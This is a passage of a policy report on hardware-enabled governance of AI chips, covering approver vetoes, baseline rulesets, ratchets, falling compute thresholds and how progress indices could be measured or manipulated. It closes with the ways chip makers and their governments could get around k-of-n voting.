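Aarne and Petrie also consider letting any approver force a lockdown, which would mean setting *e* equal to *n*. AI development could then continue only while every approver agreed. They note that this could be justified because AI may affect all of humanity, perhaps even its survival. A state behind in AI could use the veto to demand a share of the benefits, and a cautious state could use it to demand more safety. An ordinary veto lets a cautious state stop others from loosening the rules, but not from doing dangerous work the rules already permit.

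The argument is persuasive if continuing is more dangerous than stopping. But a chip cannot distinguish a refusal based on new evidence from one meant to win a trade dispute. Countries that are not approvers would also lose the use of their chips without a say.

A lockdown could also stop a hospital's chips from analyzing scans. Petrie's 2025 design would add to the danger because a chip's allowance falls to zero whenever it loses power, so a hospital recovering from a power cut would need new licenses before its chips could work again. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic, because it disrupts other work on the same system and not every threat requires one. It favors controls that can slow AI work by varying amounts.

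Slower chips might not help a hospital much either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that shut down or run at reduced capacity when a license expires. Ansari cites a design from the research organization RAND that cuts performance to 1 percent. At that speed, a model that normally answers in two seconds would take more than three minutes. That might be acceptable for a routine scan but not in an emergency.

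Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the veto only to chips used for AI research and development. Chips that run finished models would have a minimal ruleset that kept them working but prevented their use for development. This would answer much of the objection. It would also make the veto more credible, because an approver could use it without shutting down the chips its own hospitals rely on.

The two uses would be difficult to separate because they involve many of the same operations. Hospitals that rent computing power may also share chips with AI developers, so cloud companies would have to reserve chips for the hospitals before a deadlock began.

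## Limits on what future rules may contain

The minimal ruleset that would keep a hospital's chips working during a deadlock is useful only if a later vote cannot remove it. States and chip owners also have reasons to want other rules that can't be amended. A voting rule protects a state only while the state can find enough allies, and it doesn't protect chip owners, who have no vote. States worry about rules aimed at them, and owners worry that an update might make their chips report on them or let an authority secretly shut the chips down.

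Dalrymple proposes dividing control according to three standard information security properties. Any future firmware should preserve confidentiality (only the owner can read the data) and integrity (only the owner can alter it). The governing authority should control only availability, meaning whether a computation may run. Under the example rule, approvers could stop a training run at 10^25 FLOP but could never copy the model.

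Designers can build some of this protection into the hardware. A data diode stops a chip from reporting to anyone, whatever its firmware contains. But it also blocks remote attestation, so an owner would have to carry signed proofs out by hand. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the circuits that respond to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

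### What a chip may always do

A baseline ruleset is a simple, restrictive set of permissions that a chip reverts to when its ruleset expires. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. In the version they described in 2024, it would limit only the size of a cluster (a group of chips working together). Rollback protection would need an exception for the baseline ruleset, since a chip must always be able to return to it.

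The limit would work roughly like this:

1. By default, each chip exchanges data with other chips very slowly, which makes it nearly useless for work that does not fit on one chip.
2. The owner lists the chips that will form a cluster.
3. Their guarantee processors confirm that they all have the same list and that the chips' combined speed is below the limit.
4. Each processor creates an encryption key and sends it only to the others on the list, so that they alone can read its fast traffic.
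5. All other traffic leaving the cluster stays slow.

For the fourth step, a processor needs the other chips' public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could request them from an external authority or read them from a table stored on the device. A baseline ruleset would have to use the stored table, because an external authority could prevent the cluster from forming by withholding the keys.

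The 2024 report suggests averaging the bandwidth limit over several days, so that owners can load data quickly before a job and collect the results afterward. If the limit averaged one megabyte a second over three days, a cluster could send 259 gigabytes in one burst, enough for a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each. Owners could exchange whole models between clusters about 600 times in five years. That might let them combine many clusters into one large training run, if developers learn to train well enough with little communication.

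The table shows how long H100 clusters of different sizes would take to complete a training run at peak speed.

| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 years | 2 years |
| 32 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 100 | 19 months | 58 days |
| 1,000 | 58 days | 6 days |

If runs above 10^25 FLOP are dangerous, a limit of 32 chips looks reasonably safe, unlike a limit of 1,000. Members could instead set the limit at the size of the largest cluster that people can build from chips without guarantee processors, since a stricter limit would achieve little. That limit could be much higher while millions of such chips remain in use.

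Developers could also train several specialized models in separate clusters and send each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be weaker than a single large model, so they would account for it by setting the limit cautiously.

A baseline ruleset could also permanently allow particular workloads, such as running a finished model that an authority has signed as safe. Most chips that only run finished models could then work without an operating license. Deciding who may sign is difficult, because a state that could approve its own models could undermine the common rules. Also, nobody could withdraw an approval if a model later proved dangerous.

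If approvers A, B, C and D lower the threshold in the example rule to 5 × 10^24 FLOP over E's objection, or throttle a type of chip that only E uses, E could let its ruleset expire and keep its chips working in small clusters. Aarne and Petrie think this option would make states more willing to accept k-of-n approval without a veto, but that major states would still refuse to risk being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. A baseline ruleset is therefore good protection for a country that mostly runs finished models, but not for the United States or China.

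### Rules about future rules

Approvers might instead restrict what an update can contain. According to Petrie and colleagues, designers would first need a formal language for writing rules, with an exact meaning for every term. They would then have to use that language to define what they wanted to forbid, such as a backdoor. A bottom layer of firmware that no update could replace would check each new ruleset against those definitions and reject a forbidden rule even if every approver had signed it.

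The language for writing rulesets must be general enough to express rules that nobody has thought of yet, and simple enough to check. If a ruleset could be any program, the check would be subject to Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property. Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem in connection with AI workloads, but it applies to firmware too. An update's sponsors could avoid this problem by attaching a mathematical proof that the update respects the limits, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but someone would still have to define the limits.

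Numerical limits are the easiest case. Suppose the fixed layer rejects any training threshold below 10^24 FLOP. It would accept a cut from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 but reject a cut to 5 × 10^23, even with all five signatures. But the approvers could change the counter to record every operation ten times. A nominal threshold of 10^24 would then stop runs at 10^23 actual FLOP. To prevent this, designers would have to freeze the counter as well, although new number formats may require changes to it.

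It is harder to forbid "phoning home", meaning a requirement to report to an authority. A chip that never sent a message could still be blocked from running until its owner supplied a government receipt for the training data. Banning rules that depend on outside signatures would close this gap, but would also exclude the example rule, which needs signed proof that a model has passed its safety test. "Kill switch" is no easier to define, because a very low threshold or an expiry date can also shut down a laboratory's work.

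Fairness between states may be impossible to define in a form that a chip can check. A ban on rules that name a state would not stop a rule that used some technical feature to single out that state's chips for throttling. A ban on rules that mainly affect one state would also block most limits on large training runs, and the processor would need data on who owned the world's chips to apply it.

### Permissions that only grow

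A ratchet is easier to build because it only has to compare the old rules with the new ones. A strict ratchet accepts an update only if the chip would still allow every workload it allows now.

Under a ratchet, approvers could raise the threshold in the example rule from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP but could never lower it. They also could not raise the threshold and make the safety test harder in the same update, because some large models that pass the current test would fail the new one. If developers found a way to hide operations from the counter, the ratchet could even prevent approvers from fixing the bug, because the fix would forbid something the chip had allowed.

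Aarne and Petrie point out that members could get much the same effect by never forcing owners to update, since owners would install only the updates that benefited them. Owners would then have no reason to fear that a later update would make their chips report on them. But members could not start with loose rules and tighten them as evidence of danger appeared, as many governments would probably prefer to do.

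A ratchet could also begin with very strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major incident that convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. The first ruleset might forbid every workload above a moderate threshold, perhaps 10^23 FLOP. Approvers would then add exceptions for work they considered safe and might eventually allow runs up to 10^25 FLOP for models that had passed a test.

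Aarne and Petrie concede that this may seem extreme. But nearly all the world's chips would be unrestricted at first, so data centers that only run approved models could adopt the new chips first. Frontier research, which governments would have paused after the incident, could move to the new chips later.

A veto would then keep the ban in place. Approvers would have good reason to veto an exception, because they could never withdraw one they had granted.

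Members could still put pressure on owners who declined an update. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, newer chips could withhold advanced models from chips without the latest safeguards. The 2024 report suggests a similar incentive but says it would probably be too weak. If the incentive were strong enough, the ratchet would protect owners less than it appeared to, because an owner who kept the old rules would lose access to advanced models.

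### Dalrymple's aim and the 2025 revision

In Dalrymple's original vision, chips would check every rule themselves and owners would never have to report anything. Owners could not rely on that promise if a later update could add a reporting requirement. In the February 2025 talk, Dalrymple therefore wanted updates to be able to restrict later policies irreversibly, so that governments could make credible commitments. This conflicts somewhat with *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, which called for "maximum flexibility" for decision-makers.

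Two months after the talk, Petrie and colleagues wrote in a report that such restrictions were "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. Dalrymple is one of the report's four authors, so the disagreement seems to be more about what the first devices can do than about the eventual aim. The report also gives a political reason for doubt, which better engineering would not remove. The people with the power to set the rules may not want to restrict themselves.

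Petrie and colleagues say the closest substitute is to use the chips for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and never force an update. An owner could then refuse the update and any request for information, unless a national law required it to report. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* also treats enforcement as optional.

Under this arrangement, E could ignore a threshold lowered to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. For more certainty, all five approvers could lock their own chips to the lower threshold for a year, but none would want to go first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns locking part of their stock. If each locked a tenth of its chips at a time, a state that kept its word would have at most a tenth more of its stock locked than a state that stopped.

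This substitute protects owners from surveillance better than a rule about future rules would, because it does not depend on a definition of "phoning home". It offers much less to states that wanted enforcement because they did not expect their rivals to comply.

### An unamendable clause in Honduras

Petrie and colleagues' 2024 report also suggests legal limits on chip rules, perhaps even in national constitutions. Some constitutions already contain clauses that no amendment may change, but a court in Honduras set one aside. The country's 1982 constitution barred presidents from serving again, and its Article 374 prohibited amending that ban. In December 2012 Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In April 2015 the chamber declared the ban inapplicable, ruling that it violated basic political rights. Hernández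 won a second term as president in 2017.

The judges could stop applying the clause without anyone amending it. A court could not stop a fixed layer of firmware from rejecting thresholds below 10^24 FLOP. This makes firmware a stronger guarantee than a constitution, but only for existing chips, because approvers could leave the layer out of the next generation. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an older generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one is launched, so the layer might not protect a frontier developer for much longer than that.

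### Flaws that approvers cannot patch

Mistakes in an unchangeable layer cannot be corrected. Light Blue Touchpaper, a computer security blog, makes this point about Morello, an experimental processor from the chip designer Arm. A security flaw in Morello's architecture would appear in every chip built to that architecture, and would probably be impossible to fix after deployment.

A flaw in a baseline ruleset would be especially serious because chips can always return to it. Under the 2024 report's proposal, a cluster could make fast backups as long as only that cluster could decrypt them. If a bug let other clusters read these backups, owners could use them to link thousands of chips. The approvers could sign a corrected ruleset, but Petrie and Aarne note that they would need the owners' cooperation to install it.

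A permission can also become dangerous as algorithms improve, even if the code has no flaws. If developers could achieve with 10^24 FLOP what once took 10^25, a cluster of 32 H100s could do in six months what used to take five years. Approvers could not then shrink the clusters that the baseline allowed, lower a threshold protected by a ratchet, or go below a fixed minimum.

Aarne and Petrie reply that older chips without guarantee processors would create the same problem anyway. This is a good answer for small clusters, which people could build from those older chips, but a weaker one for a permanent right to train with 10^25 FLOP, because that much unrestricted computing power will become harder to assemble as the older chips wear out. Members could reduce the risk by guaranteeing large permissions for only a few years and reserving permanent protection for very small clusters.

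## Changing compute thresholds by formula or by negotiation

A fixed compute threshold becomes looser over time even if nobody votes to change it. Every year, developers find algorithms that reach the same capability with several times less computation, so a limit of 10^25 FLOP allows increasingly capable models. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at a similar rate, so the IAEA could leave its significant quantities almost unchanged for half a century.

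To hold capability constant, members would have to lower the threshold as fast as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the threshold after t years is

T(t) = T0 / g^t

where T0 is the starting threshold. The table starts from 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and uses two published estimates of g.

| Years | Threshold if g = 3 | Threshold if g = 6 |
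|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

Errors in g compound, so a twofold difference between the two estimates becomes an eightfold difference between the thresholds after three years.

The drift would also quickly exhaust a preset range. If a smaller majority could lower the threshold in the example rule from 10^25 FLOP to no less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would reach that limit in less than eight months at g = 3. Any further cut would need the larger majority.

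### Where the rates of 3 and 6 come from

The estimate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The paper compared how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard test collection for language models. It started with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of its training data. It then added a term for the year, so that each parameter and each piece of data could count for more in a later model.

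The computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. In other words, it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

This estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later improvements, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. It also averages over sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite the study's estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A threshold that fell at a steady rate would have been far too high just after that invention.

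The estimate of 6 rests on test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then used the equation

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training computation, k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of its algorithms. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within each generation share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better algorithms was worth as much as multiplying the computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

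The result depends heavily on k. The original LLaMA models give a k of 5, LLaMA 2 gives 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would never need to change if k were 1, but would have to fall to 8 × 10^18 FLOP within three years if k were 50. The equation also assumes that algorithms save the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs, which the researchers lacked the data to test.

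The two rates do not show that progress doubled between 2024 and 2025, because one study measured text prediction and the other measured test scores.

### Signs of a faster rate in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each model predicts text it has not seen. The evaluation group METR's post *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

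This does not mean that g rose sevenfold, since a larger training run also reduces loss. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by fixing the problem and applying two years of research at once. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but if it is, the new rate may not last.

Broader measures also show faster progress but differ on when it began. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributes it to reasoning models. In a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's Claude models did so only in late 2025. An index based on one company's models could therefore have missed the change for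 a year.

Training computation has also become a poorer guide to which models are most capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would not have covered these models.

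Fixing g for many years is therefore risky. The rate of 3 describes a period that ended in 2023, and nobody knows whether the pace of 2026 will continue.

### Holding capability constant or following the frontier

Members might instead want the rule to apply only to the largest training runs of the day, and then the threshold would usually rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP and grew at this rate would reach 1.25 × 10^27 after three years. One that held capability constant at g = 3 would fall to 3.7 × 10^23. Because these results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, members would have to agree on the threshold's aim before they could agree on a formula.

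Aarne and Petrie favor governing the "ever-moving frontier". They argue that better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones, so the developers with the most compute will probably stay ahead. Those developers can use their stronger models to build defenses against weaker ones. By the time a small group can train a model that once counted as dangerous, the rest of the world should be better protected against it.

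This argument is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, where a stronger model can find and repair flaws before a weaker one exploits them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, which Scher and colleagues give as a possible case where attack is cheap and defense is impractical. The argument also assumes that somebody is allowed to train beyond the threshold. If the rule is a ban, no developer can legally stay ahead by using more computation.

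Scher and colleagues want strict caps because nobody can predict how capable a model will be before training it. Their draft has three thresholds:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

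They put the main limit below the computation used for some existing models, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required its members to scrap warships they already had.

Their draft also tries to slow the drift by banning research that would make training more efficient and limiting monitored runs to approved techniques. Without such a ban, the caps would soon reach ordinary computers. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At g = 3, two H100s could do the same work after two years. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of that capability from $500,000 to about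 $8,400 in three years.

A threshold that keeps falling eventually becomes impossible to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites reliably detect data centers with about 10,000 H100s or more, but may miss smaller ones. Even 1,000 H100s running at peak speed could perform 10^24 FLOP within two weeks. A research ban might delay this problem, but it would be hard to verify and far more intrusive than a rule about chips.

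How a threshold should change depends on why a model is dangerous. If the danger comes from one developer being far ahead of everyone else, the threshold should follow the frontier. If it comes from a capability, such as helping to design a pathogen, the threshold should fall, at least until defenses improve. An agreement could use both, with a rising threshold for the most demanding safety tests and a falling one for basic checks.

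### What an index could measure

A formula could use a fixed g or measure g again each year. If g is fixed, approvers could put the whole schedule of thresholds in one ruleset, and chips with trustworthy clocks would need no further instructions. If g is measured each year, somebody would have to sign the new figure, which would give the signer some control over the threshold.

Pretraining loss is one candidate for the measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as a common measure for all developers, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). As Kaplan describes the proposal, laboratories would agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

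Loss remains informative after models have mastered most tests, but it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

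Test scores include the effects of reinforcement learning, but the result depends on which tests and pass marks the index uses. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how quickly the computation needed to classify images fell. It halved every 7.7 months for a model that was right 60 percent of the time, and every 0.67 months for one that was right 88 percent of the time. A formula based on the 88 percent mark would have cut the threshold by a factor of more than 200,000 in a year.

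Seemingly minor choices about benchmarks also affect the result. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones doubles its weight in their index. A state whose models did badly at coding could therefore slow its rivals' measured progress by arguing for fewer coding tests and more vision tests.

The most direct method would be to choose a fixed level of capability and measure each year how much computation is needed to reach it. Scher and colleagues' treaty would supply suitable information, because inspectors would see the code, data and planned computation for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Their technical body would use what it learned to adjust the thresholds. The method would work less well for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since efficiency gains in small runs may not carry over to large ones.

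### Who measures, and how often

Developers hold most of the necessary data and have reasons to keep it secret. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removal but does not describe the evidence. Approvers from rival states would be unlikely to accept a threshold calculated from figures they could not see.

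Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to that of the company's own risk staff. The evaluators would monitor, among other things, how the company divides its computation between uses. This is a reasonable way to collect data inside a company, but an international index would also need evaluators whom other governments trusted.

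Each of the five approvers in the example could appoint its own evaluator, and the index would use the middle estimate. Suppose the evaluators report annual rates of 2.5, 3, 3, 4 and 50. The average is 12.5, but the middle value is 3, so the extreme figure has no effect. Three evaluators would have to cooperate to set the result to any value they liked.

Frequent updates would keep the threshold closer to its target. At g = 3, a threshold revised once a year becomes three times too loose before the next revision, while one revised every three months becomes only about a third too loose. But frequent measurements are noisier. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, when none had occurred. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation.

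An annual update with a limit on each step would therefore be safer than an index that reacted to every signal. If the formula could divide the threshold by at most 4 each year, a false estimate of g = 50 would do limited damage. But if g were really 6, the threshold would be 3.4 times too high after three years. A minimum threshold, set at the lowest level that inspectors could enforce, would also be sensible.

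### How a party could manipulate the index

A developer that wants a high threshold has to make algorithms look less efficient than they are. The simplest way is to overstate the computation used for its newest model. If the true rate is 6 and the developer reports twice the computation it used, the measured rate for that year falls to 3. A rival that wants to restrict the leader could understate its own computation.

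Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. An index that relied on public estimates would underestimate those models' efficiency, and if the errors grew each year, it would also underestimate the pace of progress.

| Method of manipulation | Effect on the index | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
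| Overstating the computation used | Progress looks slower | Signed logs from guarantee processors |
| Hiding the most efficient model | Progress looks slower | Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models |
| Training a model for the chosen tests | Progress looks faster | Secret tests, replaced regularly |
| Changing the mix of tests | Either | The same majority as for a new rule |
| Using a shorter number format | Computation may look smaller | A common rule for converting operations |

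FlexHEG chips would help most with the first problem, because their logs already record how much computation went into a model. Scher and colleagues propose handling different number formats by counting the actual operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

Hidden models would be the hardest to deal with. A laboratory could hide a better algorithm until after the annual measurement, and its government might prefer not to know. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

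### Formula, vote or both

A deadlock over a negotiated threshold helps those who want looser rules, because the drift continues while members argue, but a falling formula helps those who want stricter rules, because the threshold keeps dropping until members agree to change it. A mixed system would apply the formula unless a majority objected.

Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, g is 3, and four of the five approvers must sign any change to the ruleset. The table shows the threshold after three years if the same members oppose every cut.

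| Method | Nobody opposes | D and E oppose | C, D and E oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote on each cut | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Formula alone | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Formula unless three object | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 |

If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, developers can train models that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. If only the formula applies, three of the five approvers cannot stop a cut in the threshold that they think is a mistake. The mixed system avoids both results, but it lets C decide whenever the other four are evenly divided.

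The mixed system resembles tacit acceptance in treaties, but chips could apply it more easily. The approvers would sign a ruleset containing the falling schedule, and any three of them could then sign an order freezing the threshold for a year. Owners would want to deliver this order to their chips because it would stop the limit from falling, whereas under a rising schedule they would gain by withholding it.

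Three approvers could still secretly sign a hold and use it only on their own chips, much as they could with a lifetime extension. Members would need attestations showing which threshold each chip was applying.

The ruleset would also have to specify what happens after a hold. If members skipped the first cut, the threshold in the second year could fall to 3.3 × 10^24, as if the schedule had started a year late, or to 1.1 × 10^24, as if there had been no hold. The lower threshold would keep capability constant, but the sudden ninefold cut would disrupt training plans and probably provoke another objection.

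For the example rule, a mixed system with an annual limit and a minimum threshold is probably the best choice, provided the schedule expires after two or three years. Members would then have to use better data to negotiate a new rate. A state that expects algorithms to keep improving quickly might still refuse to join, because it would be agreeing in advance to cuts it could stop only with two allies.

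### How existing laws change their thresholds

The European Union's procedure is close to a mixed system, except that it has no formula. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP by a delegated act, which it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also classify an equally capable model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so an outdated threshold does less harm.

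Under the article, better algorithms are a reason to change the threshold, which would normally mean lowering it, but the threshold should also reflect "the state of the art", which might mean raising it. Ansari still gave the threshold as 10^25 in April 2026, and reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Raising it would spare developers of less advanced models, but on Kaplan's figures it could also exclude some of the most capable models of 2026 unless the Commission classified them individually.

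California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it. If Kaplan counts operations the same way the law does, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold. The first review will therefore have to consider whether computation alone still identifies frontier models.

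A threshold set by executive order is easier to change or abolish. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on large training runs and on computing clusters with fast enough connections that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The US Commerce Department can change its limits on chip exports by issuing a new rule, without a vote in Congress. Its first limits, in October 2022, depended partly on how quickly a chip could exchange data with others, and Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections in China. The department rewrote its definition of restricted chips a year later. Aarne and Petrie think the new definition covered the relevant chips, since buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. This is good evidence that one government can correct a technical definition within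 a year, but rival states would have to agree on the correction first.

### Deciding which chips must carry the mechanism

A flexHEG agreement would need another threshold, for how powerful a chip can be before it must have a guarantee processor. Approvers could not enforce this threshold through the chips, because a chip built without a guarantee processor never checks a ruleset, no matter how many approvers sign it. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country able to make its own chips could start producing unprotected ones above the agreed limit. They conclude that states would have to keep renegotiating among themselves which chips need guarantee processors.

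The definition must also anticipate how manufacturers will respond. Scher and colleagues measure a chip's speed by multiplying its operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,824 (989 × 16). This measure stops a manufacturer from making a chip look weaker by quoting its speed in one format instead of another.

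An owner could get around a limit on individual chips by combining many weaker ones. Scher and colleagues therefore apply their monitoring rule to any group of chips with more total speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second. Three servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building.

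Such limits would need regular revision for the same reason as limits on training. If experience showed that small groups of unprotected chips were more dangerous than expected, members could reduce the permitted size. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100s as a possible next step. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members might allow larger groups if inspections worked well.

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming chips, although some are nearly as useful for AI as data center chips. Recalling the ones already sold would be impractical, and anyone who bought enough of them to train a leading model would probably attract attention. The exemption seems safe for frontier training today, but it would become less safe each year as algorithms improved.

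Changing the definition would also take much longer to have an effect than changing a ruleset. A new ruleset could reach every protected chip within one update lifetime, perhaps three months. A new definition would apply mainly to chips not yet made, and owners could keep using existing unprotected chips for years. Aarne and Petrie hope that owners could return some older chips for refitting. They also suggest registering data center chips that fall well below the threshold for requiring a guarantee processor. Registration costs little, and if members later lowered the threshold, they would already know where many of the newly covered chips were.

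## Control of updates by chip makers and their governments

A state that loses a vote on chip rules may still get the outcome it wants if the chips' maker is subject to its laws. The maker writes and signs most of the software a chip needs, fixes its bugs, and decides who can buy more chips. A k-of-n rule covers only the files that the guarantee processor checks, and an accelerator runs a lot of other code.

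### Changing the rules without a vote

Makers alone sign the firmware of today's accelerators. A flexHEG chip might keep that arrangement for the accelerator and require signatures from four of five approvers only for the ruleset. Suppose A, whose company makes the chips, wants to lower the threshold in the example rule from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. B and C agree, but D and E refuse, so the change fails. A could then take another route:

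1. A's government orders the company to write accelerator firmware that slows the connections between chips in very large clusters.
2. The company puts this change in the same file as the repair for a serious security flaw, and signs the file with its own key.
3. It releases new drivers (the programs through which a server controls its accelerators) that work only with the new firmware.
4. Owners install both, because refusing would leave them exposed to the flaw and unable to run new software.

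Large training runs would then take much longer, including those in D and E's countries. This is cruder than lowering the threshold, but A would need only its own company's signature. The guarantee processors would still correctly attest that the threshold was 10^25.

A would find it harder to loosen a rule this way, because the guarantee processor would still block forbidden work. The company would have to deceive the processor, for example with firmware that made the accelerator underreport its operations. Such firmware would work only if the processor relied on the accelerator's own figures.

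Blocking a change is easier. If the other four approvers sign a rule that needs a new function in the accelerator, the company can decline to write it, or A can forbid the company to export it. A would then have a veto that the voting rule does not give it.

| Lever | How the maker or its government uses it | Does k-of-n approval remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Key for the ruleset | Signs new rules alone | Yes, if the chip no longer trusts the maker's key |
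| Key for accelerator firmware | Signs code that slows or stops the accelerator | Only if the approvers must sign that firmware too |
| Drivers | Adds limits or drops support for older firmware | No |
| Withheld updates | Keeps back a repair or the code for a new rule | No |
| Operating licenses | Lets a chip's license run out | Only if the approvers issue the licenses |
| Attestation | Rejects a genuine chip or vouches for a false one | No |
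| Sales, repairs and spare parts | Refuses to supply an owner | No |

Attestation also depends on the chip's maker. When a chip signs a statement about its ruleset, outsiders trust the signature because the maker has certified that the key belongs to a genuine chip. If the maker certified a key that A's government kept on an ordinary computer, A could use it to sign false statements on behalf of a chip that did not exist. Requiring several parties to certify each chip's key at the factory would prevent this if at least one of them was honest.

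### What US law already allows

The United States can change what foreign owners may do with Nvidia's chips without access to the company's signing keys. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate exports, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The department can change rules under the act without advance notice or public comment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) explains. That notice concerns a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. Without a vote by any other government, the department published the rule in September 2025, suspended it for a year that November, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

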